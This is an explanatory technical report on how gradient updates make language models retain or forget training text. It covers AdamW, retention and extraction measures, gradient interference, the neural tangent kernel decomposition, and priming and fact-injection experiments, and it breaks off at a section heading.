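# How gradient updates determine what a language model retains and forgets during training

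## What it means for a language model to retain or forget something

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It learns to do this through many small updates to its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. The model uses the same weights for all texts, so an update that makes one text more probable also changes the probabilities of texts it saw earlier, and these changes accumulate over the rest of training. A model retains a text or a fact to the extent that the gain in probability from training on it remains later, and forgetting is the loss of that gain. Researchers can measure retention and forgetting in some detail, but no one can yet predict whether a model will retain or forget an arbitrary text.

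### How a training step works

A language model learns to predict each token in its training text from the tokens before it, so the text itself provides the correct answers. Given "The Eiffel Tower stands in", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including the actual next token, "Paris". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The loss on a text is the average loss over all its tokens.

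The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient, runs the model forward on the text and then applies the chain rule layer by layer, backward from the loss. One backward pass gives the numbers for all the weights. Moving every weight slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its number lowers the loss, and the learning rate controls how far the weights move.

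In practice, each training step averages the gradients from a batch of many texts. Pythia, a family of openly available models from the research group EleutherAI, used batches of about two million tokens, so a passage of 2,048 tokens made up roughly a thousandth of its batch. Much of the research on memory in language models relies on Pythia because every model in the family saw the same texts in the same, public order, and because EleutherAI released checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive points in training (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023, *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*).

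Few language models take the plain gradient step. The usual choice is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* and which has become the default in many software frameworks, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). Its update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_t\right)$$

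Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\alpha$ for the learning rate. The term $\hat m$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of weight decay. (Loshchilov and Hutter's own version does not multiply the decay by $\alpha$, which matters only when comparing values of $\lambda$ between papers.)

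Each part of the formula affects what the model retains. Because of the running average, a text keeps moving the weights after its batch has passed. With the common setting, which keeps 90 per cent of the old average at each step, the text's contribution falls to about half a per cent of its initial size after 50 steps. Dividing by the recent gradient size evens out the updates across weights. A weight whose gradient is steadily 10 moves as far as one whose gradient is steadily 0.001, so a text has a large effect on a weight only if its gradient there is large compared with recent ones. Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero regardless of the batch. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, both typical textbook values, each step shrinks a weight by one part in 100,000. A weight that no gradient touched would lose almost two thirds of its value over 100,000 steps, so some forgetting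 could occur even without interference from other texts.

### Texts, facts and skills

A language model may retain a particular string of words, a fact that survives rewording, or a skill that is not tied to any particular text. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that shows the difference between strings and facts. The researchers wrote passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars under a leader named Zorgon, and added them to the training data of a partly trained model. They then tested whether the model could complete a sentence from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence with the same ending, and a sentence whose ending had to be inferred by combining several sentences of the passage. Right after the model had trained on a passage, the probability of the correct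 ending rose most for the repeated sentence, less for the paraphrase and least for the inference. A model that completes a sentence correctly may therefore have learned little more than the sentence itself.

Skills need a different kind of test from facts because they have no single answer to look up. BLiMP, a standard test of basic grammar, uses pairs of minimally different sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checks which one the model assigns a higher probability. A model can lose a skill while keeping many individual facts, or the reverse, so a claim that a model "forgets less" means little without knowing whether the researchers tested skills or facts.

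### Measures of retention

The finest-grained measure is the log probability of the answer, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct words. It can show changes too small to alter what the model would write. Chang and colleagues use it to calculate a fraction that corresponds closely to retention as this report uses the term. They divide the gain in log probability that remains at a later step by the gain at its peak, shortly after the last exposure. If the log probability was −8 before training on the fact, −5 at the peak and −7 some time later, the model has retained one third of the gain.

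Recall accuracy, a coarser measure, is how often the model's answer is right. *Retentive or Forgetful?* (Cao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) used it to track 23 types of fact, such as birthplaces and official languages, with 10,000 facts of each type and five wordings of each fact. The models learned one type after another, then repeated the cycle. Models that started from random weights forgot most of each type as soon as training moved to the next, however often the cycle repeated, but models already trained on general text gradually came to retain all the types.

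The usual test of whether a model has retained exact wording is extraction. A passage is 32-extractable if the model, given its first 32 tokens and choosing the most probable token each time, reproduces the next 32 without an error. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) adopts this definition but notes that several others compete with it. Biderman and colleagues also report a less strict memorisation score, the share of the 32 positions at which the model's token matches the original. They examined only the opening of each passage because testing all the data at seven checkpoints would have taken more computation than training the model. Running a text through a model takes about a third of the computation of training on it.

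These measures can give different results for the same model. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.6 to 0.35 and no other answer exceeds 0.3, recall accuracy does not change, although the log probability drops by about 0.54 nats. The probability of another answer may rise fiftyfold, from 0.001 to 0.05, without that answer becoming the model's choice.

Strict extraction is especially brittle because one wrong token fails the whole passage. If a model gets each token right 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete only about half of all 32-token continuations perfectly. At 95 per cent, it will complete fewer than one in five. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tested passages from a published list of texts that Pythia models can recite. They failed to reproduce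 10 to 20 per cent of the passages exactly, although only a small fraction of the tokens were wrong. They suspect tiny numerical differences between computers. If so, a passage can change from "memorised" to "not memorised" without any change in the weights. The strict test also detects learning late. By step 10,000, about 7 per cent of the way through training, a Pythia model with one billion weights already ranked the correct token first at more than 80 per cent of positions in the passages it would end up memorising, though it could not yet recite many of them in full.

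Counting matching tokens can also mislead. At that same step, the passages in Eichin and colleagues' comparison groups, which the model never learned to recite, scored a little over half that level because much ordinary prose is predictable. The content can also be wrong even when most tokens match. Biderman and colleagues illustrate their score with an invented patient record. A continuation with the wrong first name, pronoun and country scores 0.7 because the words in between are right. In another of their examples, the model names the defendant correctly and mentions the trial, but it turns the statement into a question and adds the word "really", which shifts every later word by one position, so the score is only 0.3. For questions about privacy or factual knowledge, the second continuation seems to deserve the higher score.

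All of these measures describe the model's output at one moment. A relearning test instead measures how quickly the model relearns lost material, compared with how long it took to learn it the first time. The idea goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's work on human memory, and *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes its early use on neural networks. Networks that had apparently forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly, but later work found cases in which they did not.

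### How a step on one text changes the loss on another

The basic arithmetic of interference fits in one line. Take two texts, x and z, and write $g_x$ and $g_z$ for the gradients of their losses at the current weights. A plain gradient step on z moves the weights by $-\alpha g_z$. Each weight's effect on the loss on x is, to a good approximation, the rate at which that loss responds to the weight multiplied by the distance the weight has moved. Adding up over all the weights gives the first-order Taylor expansion:

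$$\ell(\theta - \alpha g_z;\,x) - \ell(\theta;\,x) \;\approx\; -\alpha\; g_x \cdot g_z$$

The dot product $g_x \cdot g_z$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. If it is positive, training on z also lowers the loss on x, and if it is negative, training on z raises the loss on x (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) summed such products over saved checkpoints to estimate how much a training text contributed to a later prediction. The approximation leaves out a remainder of order $\alpha^2$, which is tolerable when the steps are small (*Reciprocity in Machine Learning*, 2022). Halving the learning rate halves the predicted change and cuts the leading part of the error to a quarter.

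A model with two weights is enough to show forgetting. Let $g_x = (2, 1)$, $g_z = (1, -3)$ and the learning rate be 0.1.

- A step on x changes the loss on x by $-0.1 \times (2\times 2 + 1\times 1) = -0.5$.
- A step on z changes the loss on x by $-0.1 \times (2\times 1 + 1\times(-3)) = +0.1$.

Five steps on z undo the effect of one step on x. Training doesn't treat this as an error, because each of those steps lowers the loss on z, initially by about 1.0. The count of five assumes that the gradients stay constant. In a real model they change with every update, so the rule has to be reapplied at each step.

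The size of a dot product depends on the magnitudes of the two vectors as well as their directions. Gradient alignment measures only direction. It is the cosine of the angle between the text's own gradient and an update, where the update is the quantity the optimiser subtracts from the weights. It ranges from −1 to 1. An update with positive alignment lowers the loss on the text, and one with negative alignment raises it. In the example, the alignment of z's update with x is about −0.14, which is nearly perpendicular but still enough to erase x's gain in a few more steps.

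AdamW's update differs from the raw gradient, and this can change whether two texts interfere. Suppose that all recent gradients have looked like z's. AdamW divides each entry by its recent size, which turns (1, −3) into (1, −1). The dot product with (2, 1) is now +1, so the step on z lowers the loss on x by 0.1, whereas under plain gradient descent it raised that loss. Measuring interference in a real model therefore requires comparing a text's gradient with the update the optimiser actually made, which the next section covers.

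### Early work and three accounts of forgetting

Researchers observed forgetting in neural networks before language models existed. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums of single digits that contain a one until it got them all right, and then trained it on the 17 that contain a two. According to French, correct answers on the ones fell from 100 to 20 per cent within five rounds of the new training, to 1 per cent after five more, and to none by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs forget the first gradually, so this seemed to be a defect peculiar to networks, and researchers suspected that it came from the single set of shared weights that also lets networks generalise. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, found milder forgetting within ordinary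 training, with no change of task. They counted each time an image classifier got a picture wrong after getting it right earlier. Once learned, about 92 per cent of a set of handwritten digits were never forgotten, compared with only 31 per cent of a set of small photographs, and pictures with deliberately wrong labels were forgotten most. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) studied forgetting in language models in *Memorization Without Overfitting*. They trained a model once on some held-out text and then resumed normal training. The share of that text's tokens that the model predicted correctly fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models. The loss on the text kept rising, so whether forgetting had stopped depended on the measure. Eichin and colleagues have since confirmed on Pythia that larger models forget less, though their results contradict Tirumala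 and colleagues' other finding, that larger models memorise faster.

Researchers now explain such losses in three main ways. The first is overwriting, in which updates made for other texts conflict with a text's own gradient and undo what training on it achieved. Eichin and colleagues use this to explain why some passages need many repetitions to be retained. The second is limited capacity, in which the weights can store only a limited amount, commonly put at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, as in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), and training uses that capacity for whatever is frequent and useful enough to lower the loss most. The third is lost access, in which the knowledge is still in the weights, but later training has shifted the model's internal states so that the knowledge no longer reaches the output.

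The accounts overlap. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, base their explanation on capacity, but they attribute part of the benefit of size to weaker interference between gradients. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, find hidden knowledge and slow, lasting erosion in the same model. They also point out that accuracy at a single moment cannot distinguish an erased fact from a hidden one, so telling the accounts apart requires other evidence. Researchers can test whether recall ever returns without the model seeing the fact again, and whether lost knowledge is relearned faster than it was first learned. They can also test whether forgetting shrinks when the model grows and the data stay the same, and whether the directions of the intervening updates predict which texts the model forgets.

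## How an update on one text changes predictions on another

The dot-product rule describes how a step on one text changes the loss on another, but it does not explain why two texts would have similar gradients. Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply a vector by a matrix. For a single linear layer, the reason is simple enough to work out by hand.

### One linear layer

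A linear layer takes an input vector $k$ and outputs $Wk$, where $W$ is its weight matrix. Write $\delta$ for the output error, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies input $j$ and feeds output $i$, so its gradient is $\delta_i k_j$ by the chain rule. A plain gradient step therefore changes the matrix by an outer product (a column times a row):

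$$\Delta W = -\alpha\,\delta\,k^\top$$

For any other input $k'$, the layer's output then moves by

$$\Delta W\,k' = -\alpha\,(k\cdot k')\,\delta$$

Training on one input moves the outputs for all inputs along the same line, set by the error on the trained input. How far each output moves depends on the overlap $k\cdot k'$ between its input and the trained one.

Suppose the weights start at zero, the learning rate is 1, all inputs have length 1, and the loss is half the squared distance from a target output $v$. The first input is $k = (1, 0)$. The initial error is $-v$, so one step sets $W$ to $v k^\top$, and the layer now returns $v$ for $k$. The input $(0.6, 0.8)$ has an overlap of 0.6 with $k$, so the layer returns $0.6v$ for it without having trained on it. The input $(0, 1)$ has an overlap of 0 with $k$, so the layer still returns zero for it.

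A linear layer can therefore be read as an associative memory, which returns a value when given a key. The input is the key, the target is the value, and each training step writes a pair into the same matrix. The output for a query is the sum of the contributions from all pairs written so far, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the query. Retrieving a value without interference from other pairs requires mutually perpendicular keys, and a layer with $d$ inputs can have at most $d$ such keys.

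When two keys overlap, writing a value for one changes the output for the other. For example, a second write might train the same layer to return $v'$ for the key $k' = (0.6, 0.8)$. The layer currently returns $0.6v$ for that key, so the step adds $(v' - 0.6v)\,k'^\top$. The new key now gives $v'$, but the old key gives $0.64v + 0.6v'$. The layer has lost 36 per cent of the old value and added 60 per cent of the new one. If the overlap had been 0, the second write would not have changed the output for the old key.

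The dot product of two texts' gradients in this layer is $(k\cdot k')(\delta\cdot\delta')$, the overlap of the inputs times the overlap of the errors. When the inputs overlap positively, a step on one text helps the other if their errors point in similar directions and harms it if the errors oppose each other. In a real model, each token position contributes its own outer product, so the dot product sums over all pairs of positions, one from each text.

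### The decomposition for a whole model

A whole model is not linear, but a similar formula holds for a small step. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, derived it for classifiers, and Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended it to language models. It works with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If the model takes one plain gradient step on the context $x$ with correct next token $y$, its log probabilities in another context $x'$ change by

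$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \;\approx\; -\alpha\; A(x')\; K(x', x)\; G(x, y)$$

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left.

$G$ is the prediction error on the trained text. With the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the model's next-token probabilities in context $x$ minus a list that has 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. When the model confidently predicts the correct token, $G$ is nearly zero, so the update has little effect on predictions for any text.

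$K$ maps that error in context $x$ to a change in the logits in context $x'$. Each entry of $K$ is the dot product of two logit gradients with respect to the weights, one taken in context $x'$ and the other in context $x$. Researchers call this matrix the empirical neural tangent kernel. The neural tangent kernel comes from the theory of very wide networks, in which the matrix barely changes during training. If only the final linear layer is trained, $K$ is the overlap $k\cdot k'$ times the identity matrix, which gives the outer-product rule again.

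$A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log probabilities. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities in context $x'$, from each logit change. Raising all logits equally does not change the probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to illustrate this. The trained context is a sentence about the colour of joy, and its correct ending is "vermilion". The other context is a sentence about the colour of sand. $K$ is 0.6 times the identity, and the learning rate is 0.5, far larger than in practice, to make the effect visible.

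| Token | Probability for joy | G | Logit change for sand | Probability for sand, before | Change in log probability (formula) | Probability for sand, after (exact softmax) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.80 | −0.0255 | 0.776 |
| blue | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.15 | +0.0045 | 0.150 |
| vermilion | 0.10 | −0.90 | +0.27 | 0.05 | +0.3945 | 0.074 |

"Vermilion" becomes almost 1.5 times as probable as a colour for sand, though the trained sentence had nothing to do with sand. The logit for "blue" falls, but its probability hardly changes because the logit for "brown", which dominates the average, falls slightly more. If the model had already given "vermilion" a probability of 0.9 for joy, with the rest split evenly, the log probability of "vermilion" for sand would have risen by only about 0.04.

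The decomposition agrees with the dot-product rule. If $G'$ is the model's error in the other context, the loss there changes by $-\alpha\,G'^\top K\,G$, which is minus the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. With "brown" as the correct answer for sand, the formula gives a rise of 0.0255, which matches the table.

Applying the formula to real text requires adding up the effects of every token in the trained text on each token of the other text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, $K$ has 2.5 billion entries for each pair of positions. This is why *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token of each answer.

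Ren (2025) checks the formula's predictions on small and large networks in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. In a classifier of handwritten digits, a step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, but barely changed it for an image of a 0. Ren also fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen language models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers and tracked the probabilities of other possible answers. Paraphrases of the trained answer became more probable at first and then less, while scrambled versions became less probable from the start. Ren attributes the difference to two opposing effects. Similarity to the trained answer pushes the paraphrases' probabilities up, but because probabilities must sum to one, the trained answer's gain pushes all the others down. The upward push weakens as the error $G$ shrinks.

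When the model was given one training question, the probability it assigned to the answer to a different training question kept rising throughout training. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this might explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with facts from the answer to another. However, the effect of updates on a single text doesn't fully account for the rise, because the model was also training on those answers with their own questions.

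### Where the approximation fails

The formula is a first-order approximation, so it becomes inaccurate for large steps. If the learning rate in the colour example were ten times larger, the formula would predict that the log probability of "vermilion" for sand rises by 3.9. That would put its probability at about 2.6, which is impossible, while the exact softmax gives 0.77. The softmax causes all of this error, because the example holds $K$ fixed and the logits respond linearly to the weights. In a real network, a large step would also change $K$, and the logits would respond nonlinearly.

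$K$ can change over many steps, so a value measured at one checkpoint may not hold at the next. In Ren's digit classifier, the size of $K$ changed a lot during training, but the ranking of which digits affected which stayed fairly stable after roughly the first 30 of 1,000 passes through the data. But *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2026) predicts, and confirms in a toy model, that one example's influence on another can peak sharply or even change sign as a network moves between stages of learning. A measured $K$ is probably more reliable during fine-tuning. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a penalty keeps the weights close to their pretrained values, fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with a neural tangent kernel.

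The derivation also assumes plain gradient steps, and Ren leaves momentum and Adam for future work. The choice of optimizer matters even in one layer. The inputs $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, -0.9)$ have an overlap of exactly 0, so a plain step on the first doesn't change the layer's output for the second. But on the first step of training, Adam's rescaling leaves only the sign of each gradient entry, so the update treats the first input as if it were $(1, 1)$. Its overlap with the second input is then −0.8, compared with 1.0 for the first, so the two inputs interfere strongly. Later steps are less extreme because the running averages include other texts, but the rescaling remains, and a formula for AdamW has to include it.

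Swapping the two texts leaves the dot product unchanged, so the first-order approximation predicts that, from the same starting weights, a small plain gradient step on text A changes the loss on text B exactly as much as a step on B changes the loss on A. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) tested this in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* by training a separate copy of a model on each example and evaluating every copy on all the other examples. Influence was roughly symmetric for a small image classifier. For Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, they describe it as generally asymmetric, but elsewhere in the paper they call the effect of training symmetric, so the result is hard to rely on. If the asymmetry is real, the steps were too large for the first-order approximation or the optimiser was not taking plain gradient steps.

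Their more useful finding here seems to be that influence in Phi-3 followed shared words much more than shared meaning. After training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", the model was as likely to produce "C is bigger than A" as "A is bigger than C". $K$ measures similarity with respect to the model's weights, which need not match what a reader would consider related.

### An experiment on spill-over

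In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much training on a single new text changes a model's answers to unrelated questions. They call this effect priming, after the psychological term for an earlier event influencing the response to a later, related one.

Their test set, Outlandish, has 1,320 short texts written by the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each contains one of twelve keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods. Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of eleven categories. The categories range from true facts, through exaggerations and falsehoods, to stories with their words in random order. One text about hurricanes, for example, ends by naming vermilion as the colour most often associated with joy. Because many texts lead up to the same keyword, the researchers could vary the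 context while holding the word fixed.

The researchers trained the model on each text in a separate run. The text replaced one of the eight examples in a batch, for 20 batches in a row during instruction tuning (fine-tuning on questions with example answers) or for up to 40 during further training on Wikipedia. Before and after training, they gave the model openings on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is", and measured the keyword's probability. The priming score is the probability after training divided by the probability before, averaged over the openings. The memorisation score is the same ratio for the keyword in its original context.

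After training on the hurricane text, a model said that polluted water was often a muddy brown but could be vermilion. It also started describing sand and human skin as vermilion. These answers replaced ones that the model had previously given with high certainty, so the spill-over came at the expense of existing knowledge. A colour text affected answers about colours much more than answers about countries or jobs, though it still had some effect on those. When the researchers inserted two texts on different themes together, each caused as much priming as it did alone.

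Sun and colleagues then tested how well eight measurements taken before training predicted the amount of priming, including the text's length, its readability and the model's loss on it. The best predictor was the probability the model gave to the keyword in its context. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, and more probable ones caused very little. The pattern held in three families of models (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama), in two sizes of PaLM 2, and in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. It was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the model's prompt instead of training on it.

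The relation between keyword probability and priming was clear after only three appearances of the text, with one appearance every 20 batches. It persisted when the appearances were up to 50 batches apart. But the batch size was only eight, so an inserted text made up an eighth of its batch, compared with about a thousandth for a passage in Pythia's pretraining. Three exposures during pretraining would therefore probably have a much smaller effect.

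Sun and colleagues tested two remedies for priming. The first, called stepping stones, rewrites a text so that intermediate phrases prepare the reader for the surprising keyword. They applied it to the 48 texts that caused the most priming, four per keyword. The keyword became much more probable before training, and the median priming score fell by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama. The models still learned the original text. The researchers consider this strong evidence that a low keyword probability causes priming. The result is suggestive, but the rewriting also changes the text's length and wording, and choosing the worst 48 texts makes some decline likely anyway. Plain rewrites and added logical consequences did not reduce priming as much, which weakens these objections.

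The researchers found the second remedy by accident. Others had shown that keeping only a small share of the weight changes, the largest ones, often preserves what a model has learned. Keeping the top 15 per cent did preserve both memorisation and priming, but keeping the next 15 per cent instead reduced priming. The researchers then discarded the largest 8 per cent of the changes at the end of the run and kept the rest, the opposite of the usual procedure. In PaLM 2, the median priming score fell by 96 per cent, while the memorisation score stayed largely intact and prediction of Wikipedia text did not get worse. Discarding only 4 per cent had a mild effect. Gemma and Llama gave similar results. To save computation, the researchers ran these pruning tests on only four of the twelve keywords.

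### Whether gradient similarity explains the spill-over

Sun and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism, but the decomposition offers a partial explanation. A text about the colour of joy and a question about the colour of sand share words and sentence structure, so $K$ between them is probably large, and the error $G$ pushes the keyword up and its rivals down. This would account for the stronger spill-over within a theme.

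The link with keyword probability is harder to explain. All 110 texts for "vermilion" have the same test questions and starting model, so $A$ begins with the same value for each and cannot explain why some prime more than others. The error on a single step does not explain it either. A keyword with a probability of 0.001 has an entry of −0.999 in $G$, and one with a probability of 0.00001 has an entry of −0.99999, so the first update is almost equally strong in both cases.

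The total push over many steps does depend on the keyword's starting probability. To reach even odds, a keyword that starts at 0.00001 must rise about five times as far, in log odds, as one that starts at 0.1. If $K$ stays constant and a fixed share of this rise carries over to another context, the keyword that was less probable at the start will also rise more there. If the share is three tenths, a keyword that starts at 0.01 would become roughly 4 times as probable in the other context, and one that starts at 0.0001 roughly 16 times. The relation is smooth, but it could look like a threshold when the change is measured as a ratio.

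If a fixed share of the change spills over from one text to another, priming should rise in step with memorisation. Sun and colleagues tested this for other reasons and found that it held over the first five training steps in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. In those two models, the share must vary from text to text or change during training. The decomposition allows for both, so it can fit almost any outcome until someone measures $K$ for the actual pairs of texts, with Adam's rescaling included. Keyword probability is easier to measure and predicts priming well, but it doesn't show whether this account is correct.

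Pruning may reduce priming more than memorisation because priming depends on a few weights that memorisation does not need, or simply because pruning makes the update smaller. Memorisation saturates, because a probability cannot exceed one, while priming usually has plenty of room to rise or fall. Suppose that a keyword starts with a probability of 0.001 in its own context, and that training raises its log odds by 19 there and by 6 in an unrelated context, where it stays rare. If the logits respond in proportion to the weights, halving the whole update would lower the keyword's final probability in its own context only from nearly 1 to about 0.93, but would shrink its gain in the unrelated context from about 400-fold to 20-fold. Discarding the largest 8 per cent of the changes also makes the update smaller, perhaps by a lot. To test whether it matters which changes are discarded, researchers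 could instead shrink every change by a common factor until the update is as small as the pruned one.

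## How facts placed into training are learned and lost

Measuring how long a model retains a fact requires knowing every time the model has seen it. This is rarely possible for real facts, because they appear in many wordings across the training data. In an injection experiment, researchers insert invented facts into training at known steps and track the probability the model assigns to them afterwards. The experiment by Chang and colleagues, which used a fictional government of Mars, gave the method its present form and produced several of the observations that any account of forgetting has to explain.

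### The experiment of Chang and colleagues

The researchers resumed training OLMo, an open family of language models. OLMo's developers had published the checkpoints, optimiser state and data order, so the resumed run stayed close to the original apart from the inserted text. The researchers used models with one billion and seven billion weights, each at three checkpoints, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

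The experiment inserted 120 passages into the training data and tested the model on each with five copied sentences, five paraphrases and five inferences, for 1,800 sentences in all. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical wording, once every 100 steps. Another forty appeared on the same schedule but in new wording each time, and the last forty appeared only once. Each batch contained 2,048 sequences, or about four million tokens, and a passage took up part of one sequence. After this 1,000-step period, training continued for another 1,500 steps on ordinary text alone.

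Write $\ell(t)$ for the log probability of a sentence's correct ending at step $t$. Because of the optimiser's running average, $\ell$ keeps rising for a while after an exposure, so the researchers took its highest value within 50 steps as the peak. *Effectivity* is the gain from a single exposure:

$$E = \ell(t_{\text{peak}}) - \ell(t_{\text{exposure}})$$

*Retainability* is the fraction they use to measure retention, here $t$ steps after the last peak:

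$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t_{\text{last peak}} + t) - \ell(t_{\text{before}})}{\ell(t_{\text{last peak}}) - \ell(t_{\text{before}})}$$

Here $t_{\text{before}}$ is the last step before the model first saw the passage.

The log probability jumped after each exposure and then sank, but with exposures 100 steps apart it didn't sink fully, so the gains added up. The first exposure added the most, and the later ones added roughly equal amounts. The larger model gained more per exposure than the smaller one. Later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones, even when the researchers gave all checkpoints the same learning rate. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't get better at learning individual facts as training goes on. They think more data helps because more facts then appear often enough for the gains to accumulate.

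Exact recitation behaves differently, improving in later checkpoints after the same number of exposures. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) injected recent web text into Pythia checkpoints and trained a control copy of each on the same data without the injected text. Later checkpoints could recite longer stretches than earlier ones. The two results can both be right, because a later checkpoint usually gives ordinary prose a higher probability to begin with, so an equal gain in log probability makes more of the tokens the model's first choice. That is probably not the whole explanation, since recitation also improved for text whose tokens the researchers had shuffled into random order.

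In one study, a model with 6.9 billion weights could recite only about 12 tokens of a passage on average after seeing it once in a batch of 128 sequences, and fewer when the batch was larger. The study also examined rare passages that Pythia seemed to have memorised from very few appearances. About half were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt, and most of the others were variants of more common texts or followed a simple pattern.

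### The shape of the forgetting curve

Chang and colleagues plotted retainability against the logarithm of the time since the last peak and found that a straight line fitted well. The line accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variance for copied and paraphrased sentences, and more than 65 per cent for inferences. They call this a power law, but a power law, $R = c\,t^{-b}$, gives a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. Their fit is a logarithmic law:

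$$R(t) = a \log\frac{\tau}{t}$$

The decay constant $a$ is the slope of the line, and $\tau$ is the time at which the gain is entirely lost. Such a time exists because the decay is logarithmic, whereas under a power law the gain would never reach zero.

The reported numbers imply that the logarithm is base 10, which matters for any calculation with these constants. For the larger model at its middle checkpoint, with repeated text and copied sentences, the line reaches zero at 11.02 on a logarithmic scale of tokens. In base 10, that is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. In natural logarithms, it would be about 61,000 tokens, a small fraction of one batch, which is inconsistent with much of the gain surviving for hundreds of batches.

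The decay constant for the same case is 0.25, so each tenfold increase in elapsed time costs a quarter of the original gain. The fitted line gives these values:

- After 100 steps, 60 per cent of the gain remains.
- After 1,000 steps, 35 per cent remains.
- After 1,500 steps, 31 per cent remains.
- After 25,000 steps, nothing remains.

The last of these extrapolates to about 17 times the length of the observations, which ended after 1,500 steps. A power law through the values at 100 and 1,500 steps stays within three percentage points of the logarithmic curve between them, and the measurements are too noisy to distinguish the two reliably over that range. But under the power law, 15 per cent of the gain would remain at 25,000 steps.

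Chang and colleagues treat $\tau$ as an estimate of a "learnability threshold", the longest interval between exposures at which a fact can still accumulate. In their view, if a fact reappears less often than that, the model loses the whole gain from one exposure before the next, and further training will never teach it the fact. This would explain why language models do poorly on rarely mentioned facts. Under a power law, however, some of each gain always remains, so a rare fact would accumulate slowly instead of not at all. Chang and colleagues also warn that, even if their interpretation is right, the true threshold may differ from the fitted one, for instance because the training data contain related facts.

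### Batch size

The researchers repeated the experiment with batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048. The table lists the decay constants for the larger model at its middle checkpoint.

| Test sentence | Repeated text, batch of 2,048 | Paraphrased text, batch of 2,048 | Repeated text, batch of 128 | Paraphrased text, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
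| Inference | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

With small batches, each exposure generally added more because the passage made up a larger share of its batch, but the gain also faded faster. For repeated text and copied sentences, the estimated threshold fell from about 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. Most of that drop comes from counting in tokens, since a small batch uses a sixteenth as many and the model therefore makes 16 times as many updates on the same amount of text. Counted in steps, the threshold fell from about 25,000 to 10,800, a factor of 2.3.

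For someone training on a fixed corpus, the relevant count is still tokens, not steps. If a fact appears once every 10 billion tokens, large batches leave about 2,400 steps between appearances, and a quarter of the gain survives until the next one. Small batches leave about 38,000 steps, well past the estimated threshold. The comparison is not entirely like for like, because Chang and colleagues used the same learning rate for both batch sizes, although engineers usually lower it for smaller batches, and they restarted the optimiser's running averages in the small-batch runs.

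### Repetition and wording

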